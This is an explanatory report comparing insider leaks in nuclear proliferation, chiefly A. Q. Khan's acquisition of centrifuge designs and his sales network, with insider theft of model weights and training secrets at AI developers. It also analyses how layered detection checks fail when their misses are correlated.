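# Insider leaks and their detection in proliferation networks and at AI developers

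## What insiders take and where they can be caught

An insider leak is the unauthorised release of sensitive knowledge by someone whose work gives them access to it. Such leaks have shaped the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1940s, when Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, sent its documents to Moscow. Boureston and Russell (2009), in *Illicit Nuclear Procurement Networks and Nuclear Proliferation*, argue that every state seeking the bomb has relied partly on stolen secrets. Much of this knowledge has travelled through proliferation networks, which consist of suppliers, middlemen and experts who move weapons technology to states or groups that should not have it. The best-known network formed around A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who obtained centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands.

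A uranium centrifuge spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the slightly lighter isotope, uranium-235, from uranium-238. Long chains of centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235 enough to fuel a power reactor or, with more passes, a bomb.

Companies that develop advanced AI now have a similar problem with their staff. These companies' most valuable holdings are model weights (the numbers learned in training that make a model work) and training secrets (the unpublished methods, code, data choices and hardware designs behind them). In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what AI security needs most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first in importance.

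### Who counts as an insider

An insider is a person with authorised access to an organisation's premises, systems or knowledge. This includes contractors, vendors and visiting inspectors. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, lists three advantages insiders have over outsiders: access, authority over other people and procedures, and knowledge of how the place works. One of these can be enough. The 2020 edition of the IAEA's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats* gives the example of a headquarters manager who rarely enters the plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order.

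Some definitions of an insider are broader. INSA, an American intelligence trade association, includes people who once had access and people who do harm unwittingly in its *Categories of Insider Threats*. The case of Karl Heinz Schaab shows why former staff matter. Schaab was a German engineer at MAN Technologie, which made centrifuge rotors for the European enrichment consortium Urenco. He left because he felt the firm had not promoted him fairly, and set up a small business that was often short of work. In the mid-1980s two acquaintances introduced him to Iraqi buyers. According to Boureston and Russell, he sold them classified centrifuge blueprints for $40,000, and his sales of equipment and other items to Iraq came to about $1 million in all.

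A far more ordinary case is the employee who takes files to a new job. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 thefts prosecuted in American courts. In 27 of them, the insider acted mainly alone and often seems to have felt that the work was his own. About a third of these insiders used the material to get a job or help a new employer, and 37% took it just in case, with no plan for using it. Fewer than a quarter explicitly tried to deceive the company. The best-known AI case of this kind is Linwei Ding, a Google engineer who copied the company's AI secrets.

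A recruited agent acts for an outside party that wants the material. The physicist Klaus Fuchs worked for a state, passing Manhattan Project documents to the Soviet Union, but private recruiters use similar methods. In the other 21 thefts that Moore and colleagues examined, a leader drew insiders into a larger scheme. These included all 12 thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or company. In one case, a job-hunting employee met a man online who claimed to own a business that did not exist, and as their friendship grew, she sent him more and more of her employer's confidential information.

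Some insiders leak secrets without intending to. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, draws on the views of 20 experts about how AI training secrets escape. The experts ranked human intelligence methods, which include bribery and coaxing information out of staff, as the highest-priority threat. They also worried about employees who reveal secrets in casual conversation or conference talks.

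A whistleblower tells a regulator, a journalist or the public about what he or she believes to be wrongdoing or danger. He or she may take the same files as a thief and leave an identical computer log, so a monitoring system cannot tell the two apart by the download alone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among their controls against insiders. A plausible reason is that staff who trust an internal channel have less cause to take documents outside.

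### What there is to take

Insiders typically take documents and designs. These are small, and anyone who can read them can usually photograph, print or forward them. The recipient gets a specification but still has to build what it describes. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013) recounts that the Soviet Union had Fuchs's documents but had to create an entire nuclear industry to use them. That took four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project.

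Part of the delay came from the absence of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that documents do not fully convey. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, put it as "we can know more than we can tell". The time it takes to acquire this knowledge gives some idea of how much there is, since it can't be measured in bytes. American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapons designer. Dennis puts the number of such designers at the height of the Cold War at only 50. Their skill spreads when they move or train others in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, concluded that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, a later generation would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

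How much protection the need for tacit knowledge gives is open to dispute. Iran had ample information on centrifuges, yet many of its machines destroyed themselves because technicians had assembled them with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that unbalanced the rotors. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, uses the episode to show the value of tacit knowledge, but she estimates that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably only weeks of work. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states can now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help. Dennis claims only that a programme without tacit knowledge will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, but will probably not stop.

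Unlike a blueprint, model weights are enormous and work as soon as somebody runs them. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, are a 1.56-terabyte download for 2.8 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Sending a copy that size out of a building would take about 35 hours over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) treats size as an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent.

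The recipient of stolen weights avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The recipient still needs the model's architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. Most individuals could not meet that requirement, but a company or a state could do so easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such a user would also be free of the legal and commercial pressures that push developers to deploy their models safely. It reports no confirmed, public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one and arguably two leaks of leading models, though a leak can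 occur without theft.

Training secrets range from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the design underlying most current language models, is so compact that someone could have leaked it in a phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to defend. The same method may exist as code on a laptop, on a slide for management and in several people's memories, so securing one copy does little to prevent a leak.

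Someone who obtains a training secret learns a better way to build models but does not get a model to run. He can apply the method to one model after another if he has the chips, data and engineers. The potential gain is large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Some secrets lose their value within weeks, when a rival finds the same trick or a better one replaces it.

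### The five stages of a leak

Whatever the insider takes, a deliberate leak passes through roughly the same sequence, and each stage can leave evidence for a different observer.

| Stage | What happens | Possible traces |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | An outsider makes an approach, or the insider decides alone | New contacts, unexplained travel, a job offer, open resentment, lies about future plans |
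| Access | The insider reaches the material | Requests for extra permissions or for a place on a sensitive project |
| Copying | The insider duplicates files, photographs papers or memorises a method | Unusually large downloads, a missing backup tape; memorising leaves no trace |
| Transfer | The copy reaches the recipient | Emails, uploads, parcels, export papers, payments |
| Use | The recipient builds, sells or runs something | A rival product, purchases of telltale parts, foreign intelligence reports |

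Insiders often show few signs in the early stages. In the 48 American cases, 79% of them stole from their own area of work, so many didn't need to ask for extra access. Schemes with a leader were easier to notice, since in about half of them the lead insider had permission to access only part of the target. One woman asked her supervisor for a special project that would widen her access, then left the country weeks later with a company laptop and numerous documents. Employers have a more definite period in which to look for copying, because in 56% of all cases the insider stole something within a month of resigning, often in downloads far larger than that person's usual ones.

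Moore and colleagues also report warning signs in every case with a leader. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they looked back at people who had already been prosecuted, without a comparison group of honest employees who also travelled, complained or downloaded a great deal. Their sample also leaves out thieves whom nobody noticed. They caution against generalising from it.

Insider theft is commonly discovered when someone uses the stolen material, usually after the harm is done. One former employee took source code and demonstrated a slightly altered version of the product at a trade show, where his old colleagues recognised it and alerted the authorities. His employer could still hope to prevent further losses, but a company has much less hope of doing so once its model weights are running on someone else's machines, because the recipient can copy them at will and no court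 order reaches every copy.

The time between transfer and use depends on what the insider took. A stolen bomb design takes years of construction and purchasing to use, during which foreign governments may notice the factories or the orders for parts. Stolen weights need only be loaded onto suitable chips before use. The use of a stolen training secret may never become visible, because a subtle improvement in method can leave no recognisable mark on the finished model. An AI developer therefore depends more than a nuclear plant on catching the leak at the first four stages.

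### Why several weak checks are not as strong as they look

No single check is likely to catch most leakers, so organisations use several. Suppose that vetting catches a given leaker with probability 0.1, a colleague's report with probability 0.2 and computer monitoring with probability 0.3. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.) The three checks miss with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If they are independent, meaning that a miss by one says nothing about whether the next will miss, the chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

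1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496,

or about 50%. Three poor checks have become a coin toss, which is a real improvement on 30% from the best of them.

This result assumes that the three checks are independent. Without that assumption, the same success rates could give a chance of catching a leaker anywhere from 30% to 60%. It is 30% if monitoring would have caught everyone whom the other two checks catch, and 60% if no leaker ever trips more than one check. The chance can fall when some leakers are more careful than others. Suppose half of all leakers are clumsy, and the checks catch them with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, while the other half are careful enough to escape every check. The average success rates are still 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, but the chance of catching a leaker drops to about 40%. A fourth check of the same sort would still miss the careful half.

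Real insiders resemble this mixture because one advantage can defeat several checks at once. The IAEA warns that insiders can choose the weakest target and the best moment, and that their knowledge may let them bypass the protective systems. An engineer who copies files from his own project can get past the access rules, the monitoring software and the colleague at the next desk because the copying looks like normal work. A leader who recruits that colleague removes a possible informant and may also defeat a two-person rule, which requires a second authorised person to approve or witness a sensitive action.

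Checks can also depend on one another by design. If the security team opens the computer logs only after a colleague reports something, the logs help confirm a suspicion but don't make a first alarm more likely. Two programs that read the same incomplete log will both miss whatever it leaves out. By contrast, a customs officer can open a crate of rotors without the exporter's logs or the cooperation of its staff.

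## How Khan obtained centrifuge designs in the Netherlands despite warnings

The checks on A. Q. Khan in the Netherlands failed together because most of them depended on his employer. Khan, who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, joined FDO in May 1972. FDO was an Amsterdam research laboratory that belonged to the engineering group VMF-Stork. It was a subcontractor of Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, and Khan's job was to help strengthen the metal parts of the centrifuges. He first visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo within a week of starting, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005).

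### How Khan got past the controls

*The Khan Affair*, an online summary of a British government file on Urenco up to October 1979, describes the security rules and how they broke down. Britain was a partner in Urenco and had reason to blame the Dutch, so the file is not a neutral source.

The first control was clearance, which limits how sensitive a document a person may see. Khan's clearance stopped at "restricted", but FDO had hired him to work on documents up to "secret", and through a misunderstanding he received secret Urenco papers. The treaty behind Urenco also required its three partner countries to agree before a citizen of any other country could work on the project. Khan did get clearance up to "secret", but nobody told the Joint Commission that had to approve him, and a security officer had to retire over the omission. Accounts differ on Khan's proper limit. *A High-Risk Nuclear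 Stakeout* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) gives it as "confidential".

Even a proper clearance process might not have kept Khan out. Officials assumed that anyone cleared to see secrets could also see knowledge useful for making a bomb, although vetting and proliferation controls had different purposes. They may not have regarded Pakistan as a proliferation risk at the time. No one reviewed Khan's position after India's first nuclear test in May 1974, which gave a Pakistani engineer a new motive to leak. That September he wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his expertise.

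Khan also lacked official clearance to enter the Almelo plant, but according to Laufer, he went there many times with his employers' consent. According to the British file, he spent several days in a part of the site known as the "brain box" and was seen in the production area with a writing pad.

Late in 1974 UCN had Khan translate papers on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, into Dutch. He had the papers for 16 days without supervision. Under compartmentation, a metallurgist should have seen only the parts he was working on, but translating the papers showed Khan far more of the design. FDO also let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them. Khan denied passing these papers to Pakistan.

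The other Urenco partners depended on the Dutch for the last control, oversight of subcontractors. A British MP told the House of Commons in December 1979 that Khan had never worked for Urenco itself and that the Dutch authorities were to blame, according to Hansard (1979), the official record of the British Parliament. FDO may have had another security lapse besides Khan. In 1987 it emerged that two Czech trainees might have had access to its secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards, according to Kernenergie in Nederland, a Dutch website on the history of nuclear power.

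### The warnings and the responses

Several people noticed something was wrong. The most persistent was Frits Veerman, FDO's technical photographer, who had undergone security vetting for his own work on the centrifuges. *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry (Ministerie van BZK), reconstructs his warnings from earlier inquiries and security service records. The other entries below come from Laufer and Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*. The BVD was the Dutch domestic security service.

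| Date | Warning | Who received it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Khan asked for technical information unrelated to his own projects | The BVD | Began to monitor him, according to Laufer |
| 1975 | Veerman telephoned twice, anonymously, about a foreign colleague | A director's secretary at FDO's parent company | None that Veerman noticed |
| 1975 | Khan read secret papers that were not part of his translation work | Officials at Almelo | Asked FDO to move him back to Amsterdam |
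| By October 1975 | Khan reportedly asked "suspicious questions" at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland | Dutch authorities | FDO moved him off enrichment work |
| 1976 | Veerman expressed surprise, in general terms, at a foreign colleague's access | His supervisor, during a car journey | None known |
| September 1976 | Veerman set out his suspicions of Khan in detail | Directors of the parent company and a BVD officer | The BVD next interviewed him in July 1979 |
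| Mid-1977 | Veerman showed a letter in which Khan asked him for photographs of secret items | FDO's management | Asked for the letter and suggested burning it |

Laufer's early date for the BVD's interest in Khan is doubtful. He gives no source for it, and according to the British file, concerns about Khan emerged only in 1975. Time also dates the start of the BVD's inquiry to that year, after the incident at Almelo. Khan's neighbours told investigators that a black Mercedes with diplomatic plates often came to his house.

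Khan's transfer in October 1975 ended his official access to enrichment work, but he kept the knowledge he already had and remained free to travel. On 15 December he left for Pakistan with his family, supposedly on holiday, and later resigned by post. Laufer writes that Khan took copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 companies that supplied centrifuge parts and materials.

Veerman had good evidence before then. He told the September 1976 meeting that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home, and that he had more than once been offered a free ticket to Pakistan. In a 2020 interview attached to the Ministerie van BZK's *Beslissing op klacht*, the decision on a complaint he had made, Veerman explained that he had delayed because his managers had studied with Khan and he expected them to protect one another.

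The only warnings Veerman is known to have given before Khan left were the two anonymous calls, and the ministry's lawyers could not establish whether he had named Khan in them. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had informed his superiors while Khan was still at FDO, but the two main inquiries put his report in September 1976, after Khan had left. This record weakens the common claim that the Dutch would have stopped Khan if they had listened to Veerman. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about the affair, calls that claim debatable and thinks better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him.

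The authorities could still have limited the damage by acting on Veerman's later reports. From Pakistan, Khan wrote to former colleagues and contractors and used go-betweens to get more centrifuge information. Pakistan also bought 6,200 steel tubes, probably for centrifuges, and Khan visited the manufacturer's factory. He could still travel to the Netherlands because, according to the British file, the authorities did not grasp how serious the case was until 1979, nearly three years after Veerman had described it to a BVD officer.

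FDO had its own reasons to keep quiet about Khan. According to the BVD's note of its 1979 interview with Veerman, a director had told him that Khan's letter would be dangerous for FDO if the police obtained it. FDO had continued to deal with Khan after he left, and its former lawyer recalled that the criminal investigation concerned parts the firm had sent to Pakistan at Khan's request. A court acquitted FDO in November 1984, but in 1977 its management was poorly placed to receive a report about Khan.

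### What happened to Veerman

Veerman refused to give up the letter. On 7 October 1977, a few months after he had shown it to the management, FDO applied for official permission to dismiss him, saying it had too little work. He lost his job on 1 July 1978. The following year he gave Khan's letters and a tape of a phone call with him to the BVD.

Two later inquiries reached different conclusions about Veerman's dismissal. In 1986 the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against Dutch public bodies, found that the dismissal was not directly connected with what Veerman had told the BVD, and that the BVD had not acted improperly. In July 2020 the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowers authority, found it plausible that FDO had dismissed him because of his reports and had given a false reason, and it recognised him as a whistleblower. The findings are easier to reconcile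 because the Ombudsman was judging the security service and the authority was judging the employer.

Veerman also accused the state of intimidating him. He said the BVD and police interviewed him about 30 times, and that one day in 1983 officials questioned him behind locked doors and told him to keep quiet about Khan. The security service's files show three BVD interviews. The ministry's lawyers found no support for the rest, although they could not check the 1983 session because the criminal file had disappeared. His memory had also become inconsistent over the years. The evidence that FDO punished him is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the state did.

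Veerman died in February 2021. In a letter to parliament in January 2022, the interior minister expressed regret that Veerman had waited so long for recognition, but offered no compensation (Ministerie van BZK, *Integriteitsbeleid openbaar bestuur en politie*, 2022).

### Did Khan steal the knowledge, or did the Dutch hand it to him?

The Dutch government set up a group of officials from several ministries to investigate the affair, and the group reported in October 1979. In January 1980 the British MP Tam Dalyell asked in parliament why the Dutch had taken four years to tell their partner about the breach, according to Hansard (1980). Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher replied that the report examined how far Dutch officials had understood the importance of what Khan was doing. On 29 February the Dutch government sent a version of the report to its parliament and told the British that it deeply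 regretted what had happened, according to a later answer in Hansard (1980).

In that version, the investigators concluded that they could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret centrifuge data or given it to a foreign power. But they thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained sensitive knowledge through him and had saved considerable time in building a pilot enrichment plant.

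The public version also omitted the secret report's finding that Khan had access to the 4-M, a newer centrifuge then under development, according to the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel. Members of parliament learned of this only in January 2005, through a radio programme. VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (2005), the press release for that broadcast, linked the newer technology to centrifuges found in Iran and Libya, which had bought from Khan's later network. Experts had noticed that parts of Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, resembled the 4-M, although Laufer traces the P-1 to the German G-1. In December 2005, the government released the full text of the secret report, the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005), with names removed.

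*The Khan Affair* argues that the Dutch gave Khan the knowledge. Its author had previously written that Khan stole the technology, but revised that view after reading the British file. FDO and UCN gave Khan papers he should never have seen and required him to work on them. The file contains no evidence that he took the job in 1972 to spy, or that he collected information for Pakistan before 1975.

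The dates suggest that Khan's conduct was not wholly innocent. He offered his services to Bhutto in September 1974 and did the translation work at Almelo late that year. He may have arrived at FDO without a plan, but he had already approached a foreign government when he received the most valuable documents. He also asked Veerman for photographs, which is hard to explain as part of his job.

It is less certain what Khan physically took. In a January 2006 debate in the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, said that Khan had probably taken no blueprints, only contacts with Urenco's suppliers and knowledge about them. An opposition member objected that inspectors had found blueprints in Iran that supposedly matched the Dutch ones. Brinkhorst admitted that the Dutch had made mistakes but argued that they were not solely responsible for Pakistan's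 bomb, partly because centrifuge technology had not been secret until the early 1970s. That is hard to reconcile with *The Khan Affair*, which says the United States had pressed the Dutch to classify the technology in the 1960s.

Khan probably obtained the centrifuge designs because his employers gave him access, in breach of their own rules, and he chose to use it for Pakistan. Their permission also made theft hard to prove, since having secret papers at home is not evidence against someone who is allowed to translate them there.

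### The conviction and why it fell

Prosecutors decided in February 1981 to take Khan to court but did not seek an arrest warrant because they considered extradition impossible. On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. The Los Angeles Times reported that the conviction rested on two letters in which he had asked for classified information, because the Dutch could not prove that he had stolen designs. FDO had wanted to burn a letter of this kind.

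Khan appealed, and on 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void because it was unclear whether he had ever received it. This annulled the verdict, but the judges did not find him innocent.

The prosecutors could have prosecuted Khan again but chose not to. Laufer explains that they could not serve a summons on him in Pakistan or recover the documents he had taken there. The government later argued that a second trial would probably have ended in another conviction in absentia. The date of the decision is uncertain. The Rijksarchiefinspectie, the inspectorate of state archives, dates it to August 1985 in its report *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005), while Kernenergie in Nederland dates it to June 1986.

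In 2004, two of the original judges asked for Khan's criminal file, but an archivist could not find it. The inspectorate later looked for the file and concluded that someone might have destroyed it, but could not rule out other explanations because the archive kept no proper record of files lent or destroyed. The inspectors had often found similar disorder elsewhere, so the loss is weak evidence of a cover-up.

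### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to let him go?

Ruud Lubbers, economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, had added to suspicion of a cover-up when he said on Dutch radio in August 2005 that American intelligence had preferred the Dutch not to arrest Khan. Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* quotes him describing the Americans' reasoning as "Let him go, we will follow him". Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that he named two occasions, 1975 and 1986.

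Lubbers held high office on both dates, so he was in a position to know. The request would also match later American conduct. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official from 1991 to 2001, told the Los Angeles Times that Washington could have stopped Khan's network at any time but that "the case for waiting prevailed". His account is evidence only that American officials were willing to watch and wait years later, when Khan was selling to other countries.

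Nobody has produced a document recording the request or a second witness to it. According to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*, the State Department declined to discuss events from so long ago. The Dutch justice minister told parliament that he knew of no source for the claim, though one member pointed out that the minister had cited his files before admitting that the criminal file was missing. Another member cited press reports of a weaker version, in which Lubbers had heard nothing from the CIA and therefore assumed that he did not need to have Khan prosecuted. Laufer also mentions two American requests, but he dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. His chronology appeared a month after the broadcast, so it may not be independent confirmation.

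An American request is possible but unproven. It would not explain why FDO gave Khan secret papers or why the summons was defective, but it might help explain why the Dutch made so little effort to hold him afterwards. Khan kept visiting the Netherlands secretly, and the authorities let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds. When they detained him in December 1988, they expelled him.

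## How Khan's sales network was traced through its goods and customers

Khan ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme from 1976 to 2001 and bought parts for it from Urenco's suppliers. In the Carnegie Council's *Shopping for Bombs* (2006), the BBC journalist Gordon Corera described how Khan's buyers visited a businessman at home with a drawing of a centrifuge part, asked his price and offered him 50% more. By the late 1980s Pakistan had the technology for a bomb, and some of the same people had begun selling it to other countries.

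### The three known customers

The businessmen played at least as large a part as Khan in the first major sale. In 1987 Iranian officials met members of the network in a Dubai hotel room and paid about $3 million for a set of centrifuge designs. Khan was absent, and Corera says he received less than a quarter of the money. But Bunn (2009), in *Corruption and Nuclear Proliferation*, gives a price of $10 million for designs and components. In the mid-1990s Iran also bought about 500 centrifuges. Albright and Hinderstein calculate in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that these could have enriched only enough uranium in a year for a quarter of a bomb.

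The other dates below come mainly from the Los Angeles Times and from Pollack (2012), in *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*.

| Customer | Purchases | Earliest warning on record | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Designs in 1987, centrifuges in the mid-1990s | 1989, a report to the CIA | 2003, inspections in Iran |
| North Korea | Centrifuges and drawings in the 1990s, partly in exchange for missiles | Late 1998, American intelligence | 2004, Khan's confession |
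| Libya | Some designs and parts in 1991, a complete enrichment plant under a 1997 deal | By April 2000, British and American intelligence | Late 2003, a seized ship and Libya's own disclosures |

The first warning about Iran was confirmed after fourteen years, compared with less than four for Libya. The Libyan order was far larger and left more evidence to find. The network promised Libya a whole plant with 10,000 P-2 centrifuges, Pakistan's second model, for about $100 million. Each centrifuge has roughly 100 different components, so Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the order involved about a million parts.

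Khan could not have made that many centrifuges in his own laboratory without attracting notice. His associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged production elsewhere. A Malaysian factory made aluminium parts, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and a South African firm built the pipework to feed uranium gas into the centrifuges. Companies in Dubai received the goods under false declarations of their final use, repackaged them and sent them to Libya.

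Few of the people involved knew the whole scheme. Tahir described it as a loose network without a rigid hierarchy, according to a press release by Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004). An investigator told the Los Angeles Times that the main members had never all met together. This separation protected the smugglers, because an informant or an arrest in one country exposed only part of the business.

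### Why Pakistan did not stop its chief scientist

Khan had persuaded Bhutto that secret purchasing required large sums of cash that nobody else checked. This arrangement had some use for a programme that depended on evading foreign export controls, but it also gave Khan a way to hide his own sales. Bunn writes that Khan reportedly paid off successive officers in charge of security at his laboratory. Those officers were best placed to notice whole centrifuges leaving the site, some on Pakistani military aircraft.

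Some of Khan's superiors may also have approved the sales. In a letter to his wife in December 2003, Khan blamed one general for the Iranian deal and said another had accepted a $3 million bribe from North Korea. But he has since given several incompatible accounts, as Pollack points out, so his claims are weak evidence. Corera thinks Khan acted largely alone but that officials had a good idea of the North Korean exchange. Bunn suspects a mixture of official approval and corruption. If a superior did approve a sale, the controls did not apply to it, so that sale does not show that they failed.

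Pakistan investigated Khan after General Pervez Musharraf took power in October 1999. Its anti-corruption bureau compiled a dossier of 700 to 800 pages, which reportedly listed nine houses, $8 million in bank accounts and a 10% cut of his laboratory's contracts. The bureau feared that Khan's allies could destroy it, so it dropped the case. Musharraf imposed audits on the laboratory and let Khan's contract as its head expire in March 2001.

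That removed Khan's access but left him with his suppliers, his designs and an unfinished Libyan order. By then production had moved abroad, where Pakistani auditors could not see it.

### What export checks caught

Khan's purchases exposed him early on as a buyer. In 1978 a British company sold Pakistan high-frequency electrical equipment for centrifuges, and the investigations that followed pointed to him. European authorities later monitored his suppliers' telephones and order books. One supplier told Corera that he knew the authorities were watching every deal he did with Khan.

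Those watching Khan nevertheless missed his change from buying to selling. Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, read about the Iranian link in 1991 but recalled that when Khan travelled, "we thought it was probably related to imports rather than exports." They knew that Khan bought for Pakistan, so an order for Iran looked like another Pakistani purchase.

Individual goods also revealed little about their purpose. The Malaysian factory, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), bought 300 tonnes of aluminium in grades that no export rule covered. Its staff believed they were making parts for the oil and gas industry. Malaysian nuclear experts who later saw photographs of the finished parts could not confidently identify them as centrifuge parts. Their difficulty is believable because casings and flanges have many ordinary uses, although the police had a reason to defend a local firm whose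 majority investor, according to Pollack, was the prime minister's son.

A country's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree to control nuclear exports, sometimes helped the network. Albright and Hinderstein explain that because South Africa and Turkey both belonged, companies there could import from other members with practically no check on what they would do with the goods.

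### Sources and surveillance outside Pakistan

Moving production abroad solved Khan's problem at home but exposed him to foreign spies. His laboratory was very hard to penetrate, but spying was easier in Dubai and Malaysia, where the Americans probably intercepted the network's calls and emails. By April 2000, intelligence showed that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya. Five months later, it showed that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. In March 2002, a British assessment placed the network's base in Dubai and its factories in Malaysia.

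Information also came from human sources, the best known of whom are the Tinners, a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had worked with Khan since the 1970s, and in April 2002 Tahir placed Friedrich's son Urs at SCOPE as a technical consultant. Urs later told Swiss television he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment on the BBC China, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Tinner Talks* (2009).

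Sources disagree about when the CIA recruited Urs Tinner. A New York Times account summarised in Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N-supplies, says NYT* says it was in 2000, and that Urs later brought in his father and his brother Marco. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*, say the family changed sides in 2003. If the earlier date is right, the CIA had a source in the factory from the time Urs arrived, and it let production continue. If the later one is right, the intelligence of 2000 to 2002 came from elsewhere, and the Tinners mainly helped to finish tracing the network.

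Urs Tinner's colleagues at SCOPE noticed nothing wrong. He collected each drawing once a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer, explaining that he was protecting trade secrets. These habits, which a careful employer would encourage, kept the staff from learning what they were making. When he left in October 2003, he took the computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

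A source inside the network could also withhold information. ISIS (2008), an American research institute, reported that the Tinners gave the CIA information and undelivered centrifuge parts but apparently did not mention the nuclear weapon designs they held. According to Dawn's account, they also helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran.

The family's work for the CIA complicated the Swiss prosecution. The government destroyed files from the case, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists. In September 2012 a court accepted a plea bargain. It sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41, and gave their father a two-year suspended sentence, according to Swissinfo. The brothers had already spent longer than their sentences in custody. Jordans and Keaten reported in *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring* that the plea bargain cited the family's help to the CIA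 as a mitigating factor.

### The seizure of the BBC China

In August 2003 workers in Malaysia loaded five containers of centrifuge parts onto a ship. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, which summarises a press report, describes how American satellites followed the cargo to Dubai. There the network relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned freighter, the BBC China. The ship passed through the Suez Canal on its way to Libya, but American and Italian authorities diverted it to the Italian port of Taranto. They removed the five containers in early October.

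The Malaysian police list of the contents totals about 25,000 aluminium parts, including 2,208 casings. According to ETV Bharat, James Lawler, a former CIA officer who led operations against the network, described "hundreds of thousands of nuclear components". The police list may be incomplete, but it does not support a figure that high.

The seizure came at the end of a production run in which SCOPE had sent parts to Dubai in four stages between December 2002 and August 2003. SCOPE made only about 15% of all the components meant for Libya. The authorities were acting on a tip about SCOPE's crates and found them, but they left many centrifuge parts from Turkey on the ship. Those parts travelled on to Libya, which later handed them over. Tahir claimed that he sent another Turkish consignment two weeks after the seizure and that it arrived without difficulty.

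The captured parts were most useful as evidence to show other governments. The crates carried SCOPE's logo, and on 10 November CIA and MI6 officers took the matter to the Malaysian police, who detained Tahir. He named suppliers in several countries and described an earlier delivery of two containers of used centrifuges to Iran. The Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash, in two briefcases.

American officials said the seizure finally persuaded Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his weapons programme, but it cannot have been the only reason. His son approached MI6 in March 2003, and Corera dates the first secret visit by CIA and MI6 experts to September, both before the seizure. The Libyans were reluctant to admit everything they had, so the seizure probably did more to make them disclose it than to start the talks.

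### Inspections in Iran

The IAEA traced Khan separately, through Iran. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced that Iran had a secret nuclear site at Natanz, and inspectors went there in February 2003. They saw an array of centrifuges and a hall with room for about 50,000 more. An Iranian official told them that the information for the centrifuges had come from the internet.

One inspector, Trevor Edwards, had worked at Urenco in the 1970s, when Khan was at its Dutch subcontractor. He recognised Iran's centrifuges at once. Corera told the Carnegie Council that their dimensions and tolerances matched the models Edwards remembered. Copying the design so closely had saved Iran a great deal of work, but it also helped show inspectors where the design came from.

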